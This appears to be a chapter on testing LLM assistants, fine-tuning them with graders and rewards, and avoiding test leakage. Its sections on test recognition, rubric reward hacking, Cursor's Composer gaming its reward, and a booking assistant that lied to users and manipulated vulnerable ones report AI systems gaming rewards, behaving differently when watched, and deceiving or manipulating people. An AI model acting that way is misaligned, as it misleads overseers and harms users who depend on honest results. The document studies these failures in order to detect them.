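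Even tests on the production system can miss a fault that affects few requests. Suppose that requests sent to the wrong server were 20 percentage points more likely to fail (an invented figure). With 0.8% of requests affected, the overall success rate would fall by only 0.16 points. Under the assumptions behind Miller's estimate of 969 cases for a 3-point difference, detecting that drop would take about 340,000 cases. In the worst hour, with 16% of requests affected, it would take about 850. A team that ran the same cases on both types of server would need only about two dozen, because it would see the whole 20-point difference. But the team would have to suspect that the server matters and record which one handled each request. If it compares results by server, region, model and session length, it will get more false alarms.

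The stray Thai and Chinese characters were much easier to detect, because code can search English conversations for them. The main false alarms would be conversations in which someone had asked for a translation.

OpenAI's expert testers had also warned it. Willison (2025) thought the company's biggest mistake was to give automated tests and A/B results more weight than that warning, and OpenAI called the release the wrong decision. That is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers feel uneasy about a model that then causes no trouble, and if they object to most releases, an objection is weak evidence. A reasonable compromise is to delay the release for a few days while the testers collect the replies that bothered them. Other people can then compare replies from the old and new versions without knowing which is which. False alarms would also delay releases under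 this approach.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has also studied a method that doesn't require anyone to foresee each fault. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take users' conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model then writes the next reply. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour, and model graders estimate how common the known kinds will be. This resembles a shadow run, except that it uses stored conversations.

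According to the paper, the method would have exposed a fault in GPT-5.1 before its release. The fault was "calculator hacking", a new form of reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward without doing what the developers wanted. The test was retrospective, so the researchers already knew about the fault.

The researchers also compared replay with a set of deliberately difficult prompts across several GPT-5 releases. In 13 comparable cases, the true rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts in seven. For GPT-5.4, the researchers committed to forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at results from real traffic. On average, the forecast rates were no more accurate than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. The worst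 forecast was again for calculator hacking, at 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns when the true rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay system and the real one, such as tools that didn't behave as they do in production.

Replay also needs a lot of data to find rare faults. At the true rate of calculator hacking, a team would have to replay about 8,500 turns to have a 95% chance of producing at least one example, and the audit would then have to detect it.

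### Models that recognise tests

Another advantage of replay is that models suspect a test about as rarely in replayed conversations as in real traffic. Artificial cases are easier to recognise. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Recognising a test need not change a model's behaviour, and cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that Anthropic has barely estimated the effect for this model. In a small and tentative experiment, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found that Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the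 prompt said that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The previous version's behaviour hardly changed. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured made a large one. An artificial case can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is, which is a reason to build cases from real conversations and leave out hints about what they measure. But these experiments concern safety tests and tasks that tempt a model to cheat. They don't show that a model would handle a routine refund differently because the ticket was invented. The shop could check for this by comparing results on real and invented tickets about the same problem.

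## Can test data and graders be reused for fine-tuning?

A team with good tests already has most of what it needs for fine-tuning, which is further training on examples or rewards chosen for a particular use. According to Husain, assembling good data is 99% of the work of fine-tuning, and an evaluation system already collects much of that data. But a test case or grader becomes less useful for testing once a team uses it for training, because training fits the model to it.

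### One trace as training data

Suppose a customer of the invented shop writes that one of the two $12 mugs in order 5120 arrived chipped. The assistant checks the customer's identity and reads the order, but then refunds $24 instead of $12. The ticket comes from live traffic and isn't in the test set.

The simplest way to make training data is to run assertions and graders on recorded traces and keep those that pass. Training on them makes the assistant's messages and tool calls in those traces more likely. The policy grader fails the mug trace, so the team leaves it out. At the error rates measured earlier, this kind of filter would keep 792 of 880 good traces and only six of 120 bad ones. But it mostly keeps tickets that the assistant can already handle. To get a good example of a partial refund, the team can rerun the mug ticket several times on a copy of the shop's database. If the assistant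 gets it right 30% of the time, eight attempts have about a 94% chance of producing at least one correct trace.

An employee can instead correct the failed trace, changing the refund to $12 and rewriting the reply to match. Correcting only the reply would teach the model to promise $12 while requesting $24. The team should also run the corrected tool call on the database copy to replace the recorded confirmation, which still shows $24.

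The original and corrected traces can also form a preference pair. Both start with the same ticket and lookups, then one continues with a $12 refund and the other with a $24 refund. Training makes the better continuation more likely relative to the worse one. The two should differ in little else, because if the better one also has a warmer apology, the model may learn to apologise more instead of refunding the right amount.

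Rechat corrected outputs in this way for Lucy, its assistant for estate agents. Many of Lucy's failures were small mistakes in the final output, so the tool for reading traces let people edit that output and save it for training. Husain also recommends generating new requests with a model and using existing assertions and graders to remove bad examples. Fine-tuning fixed many failures that prompt changes had not, though he gives no figures. Current models follow format instructions much better than those of 2024, so the gain would probably be smaller today.

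In Husain's view, fine-tuning is best for syntax, style and rules, while current facts belong in the model's input. A model trained on hundreds of replies that mention a 30-day returns period might keep mentioning it after the shop changes to 14 days.

A team can also use its scores to improve a product without training the model. In automatic prompt optimisation, software rewrites a prompt, tests the new version and keeps changes that raise the score. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same. The team can read the new prompt and easily restore the old one. However, a prompt can still overfit the cases used to choose it.

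### Copilot's grader as a reward

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each task several times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Nobody has to write a perfect answer, but the grader influences the model much more than it does when used to filter training data.

Microsoft used the same grader to filter training data and to reward the model behind Copilot's inline suggestions. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* describes how the reward worked. In the first phase, the model made eight attempts at each editing task. Code checks could fail an attempt, for example if the edited program no longer compiled. A general-purpose model then scored the attempt against 14 criteria, and a score of at least 0.8 out of 1 earned the reward. Training skipped tasks that the model nearly always or rarely passed, because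 attempts that all get the same reward give the model nothing to learn from.

Microsoft had 17 rules for the format of a suggestion. Breaking any of the 13 critical rules, for example by naming a file that wasn't in the prompt, made a suggestion unusable or visibly faulty. The other four covered wasteful but harmless edits, such as deleting a line and adding it back unchanged. Microsoft enforced all 17 rules when it filtered training data, and had a model rewrite examples that broke them. For the reward, it enforced only the critical rules. Among 12 checkpoints, those trained with the more lenient reward generally completed more programs correctly. The checkpoints differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't establish that leniency helped. It's plausible that it did, because a strict reward gives no credit to a useful but untidy suggestion, while a strict filter only requires some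 examples to be rewritten.

The main grader often missed the misplaced insertions that Microsoft's staff had noticed. Microsoft suspected that a fifteenth criterion would make the grader worse at the other 14, so it added a second grader that checked only for this fault and could veto the reward. It also repeated 355 corrected examples five times each in the training data. During that stage of training, the share of insertions in the right place rose from 73.2% to 76.9%, measured on training data. Microsoft didn't test the second grader and the repeated examples separately. In the second phase, another grader rejected unfinished completions, such as a test without its assertion.

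A simpler addition failed. To encourage suggestions with several edits, Microsoft tried adding 0.1 to the score of a good enough suggestion if it had two edits and 0.2 if it had three or more, and subtracting 0.1 for a single edit. Some models then added pointless edits, such as trivial comments. Nine candidates trained with versions of this bonus made slightly more edits than nine trained without it (a median of 1.41 against 1.33), but did worse on most measures of quality. Microsoft removed the bonus.

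### Do rubrics make better rewards?

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to answer medical questions. It tested the model on 1,000 held-out cases from HealthBench, a benchmark with criteria written by physicians.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating experts' answers | 20.4% |
| Reward: grader's overall score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
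| Reward: the same, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Reward: rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Reward: rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Reward: rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

The best rubric reward beat the plain score by 12 points, but giving the grader only a reference answer, with no rubric, beat it by nearly eight. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from telling the grader what a good answer contains. A rubric written without a reference answer did no better than a reference answer alone.

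GPT-4o-mini graded outputs in both training and testing, which favours every method that used its grades as a reward. The comparison with imitation is the least fair, because imitation didn't involve training against the grader. Some of the improvement was probably real, since rubric rewards also beat plain scores by a relative 7% on multiple-choice science questions.

A larger grader may not help much. *QUBRIC* (2026) changed only the grader used in training, and a grader with 32 billion parameters worked about as well as one with 235 billion or a version of Claude Sonnet. The Claude grader also rewarded longer answers, so more of the trained model's outputs reached the length limit.

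The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) argues that a reward based on separate criteria is harder to exploit than a single score. Experiments that track models through training suggest that separate criteria may not be enough to prevent exploitation.

### When training exploits the grader

A team measures a grader's error rates on outputs from its current model. Suppose the grader wrongly passes 5% of bad replies. Reinforcement learning with that grader rewards whatever the wrongly passed replies have in common, so the model produces more replies like them and the measured error rate no longer applies.

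In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. On medical questions, the two graders' scores rose together at first. The score Claude gave then peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. On science questions, Claude's score fell about 22 points from its peak. A fixed difference in strictness between the graders would not explain why their scores moved in opposite directions.

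Their remedy is to leave out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so the model can't rely on the same easy points. For the largest model on science questions, this raised Claude's average score late in training from 50.4% to as much as 57.4%. But the same model had peaked at 67.5% without the remedy, so stopping at the right time would have helped more.

A more accurate grader also helps. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) trained one model with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and another with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. On medical questions, a panel of three leading models then checked criteria that each grader had just begun to count as met. The panel unanimously rejected 39% of GPT-4o-mini's new passes early in training and 65% by the end, compared with 15% to 21% throughout for GPT-OSS-120B. Both graders made similar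 mistakes, such as passing an answer that did only one of two required things, or giving credit for a point that the answer never stated.

An accurate grader can't make up for an incomplete rubric. The panel preferred the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the original on 85.8% of medical questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and under 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted material. If the shop's rubric rewarded every reply that quoted the policy, the assistant might quote it to someone who had only asked where a parcel was.

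These studies leave some doubt about the cause, because the stronger graders are models too. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, instead planted known biases in the reward. One version gave answers a bonus for self-praise. Ordinary training raised Qwen3-4B's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with this bonus lowered it to 36.1. The model learned to exploit the planted bias in six of eight experiments.

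The damage did not always appear in general tests. When the researchers trained the model to follow instructions and gave the same bonus, its score on an instruction-following test fell from 31.7 to 23.7, but its score on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark, hardly changed.

All these experiments used models much smaller than the leading ones, so training may start to do harm at a different point in the leading models.

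### Learning from what users do

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains on users' reactions instead of a grader's scores. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025), explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, the average reward for showing it is:

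0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on later suggestions elsewhere in the code.

This type of training needs users' reactions to the current model's suggestions, so Cursor has to release each new version before it can collect the next batch of data. In 2025 the cycle took one and a half to two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If that increase is relative, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the benefit came from showing fewer suggestions that users didn't want.

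Accepted suggestions give a clear signal, but rejections are often ambiguous. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source system that counts a suggestion as rejected if the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. A user who spends longer than that reading a long suggestion carefully could be counted as having rejected it.

By March 2026 Cursor was using the method for Composer, the model behind its coding agent, and could release a new version every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe two ways in which the model exploited the reward. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty for failure by making a broken call when it was likely to fail a task. Cursor fixed this by counting such calls as failures. Composer also learned to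 ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward. The shop could create the same problem if it left tickets passed to employees out of its training data, since the assistant might learn to hand every hard ticket to an employee.

Cursor argues that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, because they are trying to get work done. This is more convincing when users can see the result. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested a case where users can't. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on approval from simulated users who wanted to book a trip. The booking tool returned an error that the users couldn't see, and they tended to rate the assistant badly if it mentioned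 the error. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip.

In another experiment, users told the assistant about harmful urges, such as drug use. Only 2% of them rewarded encouragement. The assistant learned to recognise these users from their background details and encourage them, while giving everyone else normal advice. An average over all users would barely have shown the change. The researchers also used model graders to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some cases, but in others the assistant learned subtler forms of manipulation.

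The users were simulated, and the model was small and is now old. But OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training the GPT-4o update that it later withdrew because it flattered users, which suggests that approval from real users can mislead training too. The shop has the same weakness as the booking assistant, because a customer may give a thumbs-up when the assistant promises a refund and discover days later that no money has arrived.

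### How reuse can inflate a score

Cases can leak between the training data and the test set. Suppose the shop fine-tunes its assistant on traces that include 40 of its 200 test tickets. The assistant still succeeds on 80% of new tickets, but it now passes all 40 that it trained on. Its score will be about (40 + 0.8 × 160)/200, or 84%. That looks like a gain of four points, although customers would notice no difference.

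Test tickets can easily leak into training data because they are often the ones a team most wants the model to learn. Husain points out that the prompt for generating training requests is almost identical to the one for generating test cases, so the two sets may contain near-copies. On one benchmark, Yang and colleagues kept only the 368 test questions that did not appear in their training data. The shop should divide its tickets into training and test sets before anyone corrects or rewrites them.

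Information can also leak through the grader. Microsoft used the recorded reactions in its Pseudo-Online Evaluation (POE) to adjust its main training grader through automatic prompt optimisation. Over 24 rounds, an agent compared the grader's verdicts with what programmers had done and rewrote the grader's instructions. False negatives fell by 8.4% and false positives by 1.1%, measured on the same recordings used for the rewriting.

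Microsoft then trained the suggestion model against this grader and reported the model's results on the same POE recordings. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* acknowledges that those results may not be independent of the grader's development. The model could have learned what the grader had learned from those recordings, which would raise its POE score more than its performance on new code.

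Other results show that the model did improve. Augmented HumanEval runs the completed programs against tests, and Microsoft did not use it for training. On its multi-line tasks, the share of working programs rose from 53.9% before reinforcement learning to 75.9% at the end of the first phase.

### What each safeguard catches

Held-out cases can show that a model has memorised its training examples, but not that it has learned to exploit the grader. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the training grader's score rose on the evaluation questions even though none were in the training set.

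A different grader can detect this if it makes different errors. Changing only the rubric is a weaker check. *Rubricon* (2026), for example, tested its trained models on 500 held-out prompts with criteria written by physicians, but used the same model to grade training and test. Some comparisons should also be made without a rubric, by judging only which answer is better, since a second grader with the same rubric will miss whatever the rubric leaves out.

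Running a panel of leading models throughout training is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper warning sign that needs no other grader. They put the rubric in the trained model's prompt, collect its answers, and measure how much less probable those answers become when the rubric is removed. The gap shrinks as the model comes to follow the rubric unprompted. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. It could therefore help a team decide when to stop training, but it can't detect a fault in the rubric itself.

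Fresh human labels have confirmed some gains from rubric training. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a labeller compared 100 pairs of answers blind and preferred the trained model's answer in 72 cases and the base model's in six. The labels weren't fully independent of the training, because the labeller could see the rubric's headings. The base model was also easy to beat, because it had not been trained to follow instructions. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), people preferred the trained model in 50.7% of comparisons and the original in 8.7%, while a majority of model graders preferred the trained model in 63.3%. The test was small, and the people weren't experts.

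A live experiment can show whether the improvement matters to users. Copilot's second-phase model completed more programs correctly in offline tests, but users kept less of its code until Microsoft changed the editor. Cursor reports that in an A/B test of Composer, 2.28% more of the agent's edits stayed in the code and 3.13% fewer users sent dissatisfied follow-ups. Cursor gives no confidence intervals, and both measures are probably close to what the training rewarded.

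The main outcome of a live experiment should therefore be something that training did not reward. If the shop trains the assistant on policy grades, it can judge the result by whether customers receive the right refund and don't need to write again. But if it trains the assistant to prevent second messages, a fall in these messages would be poor evidence of better service, because the assistant might have learned to discourage customers from writing.
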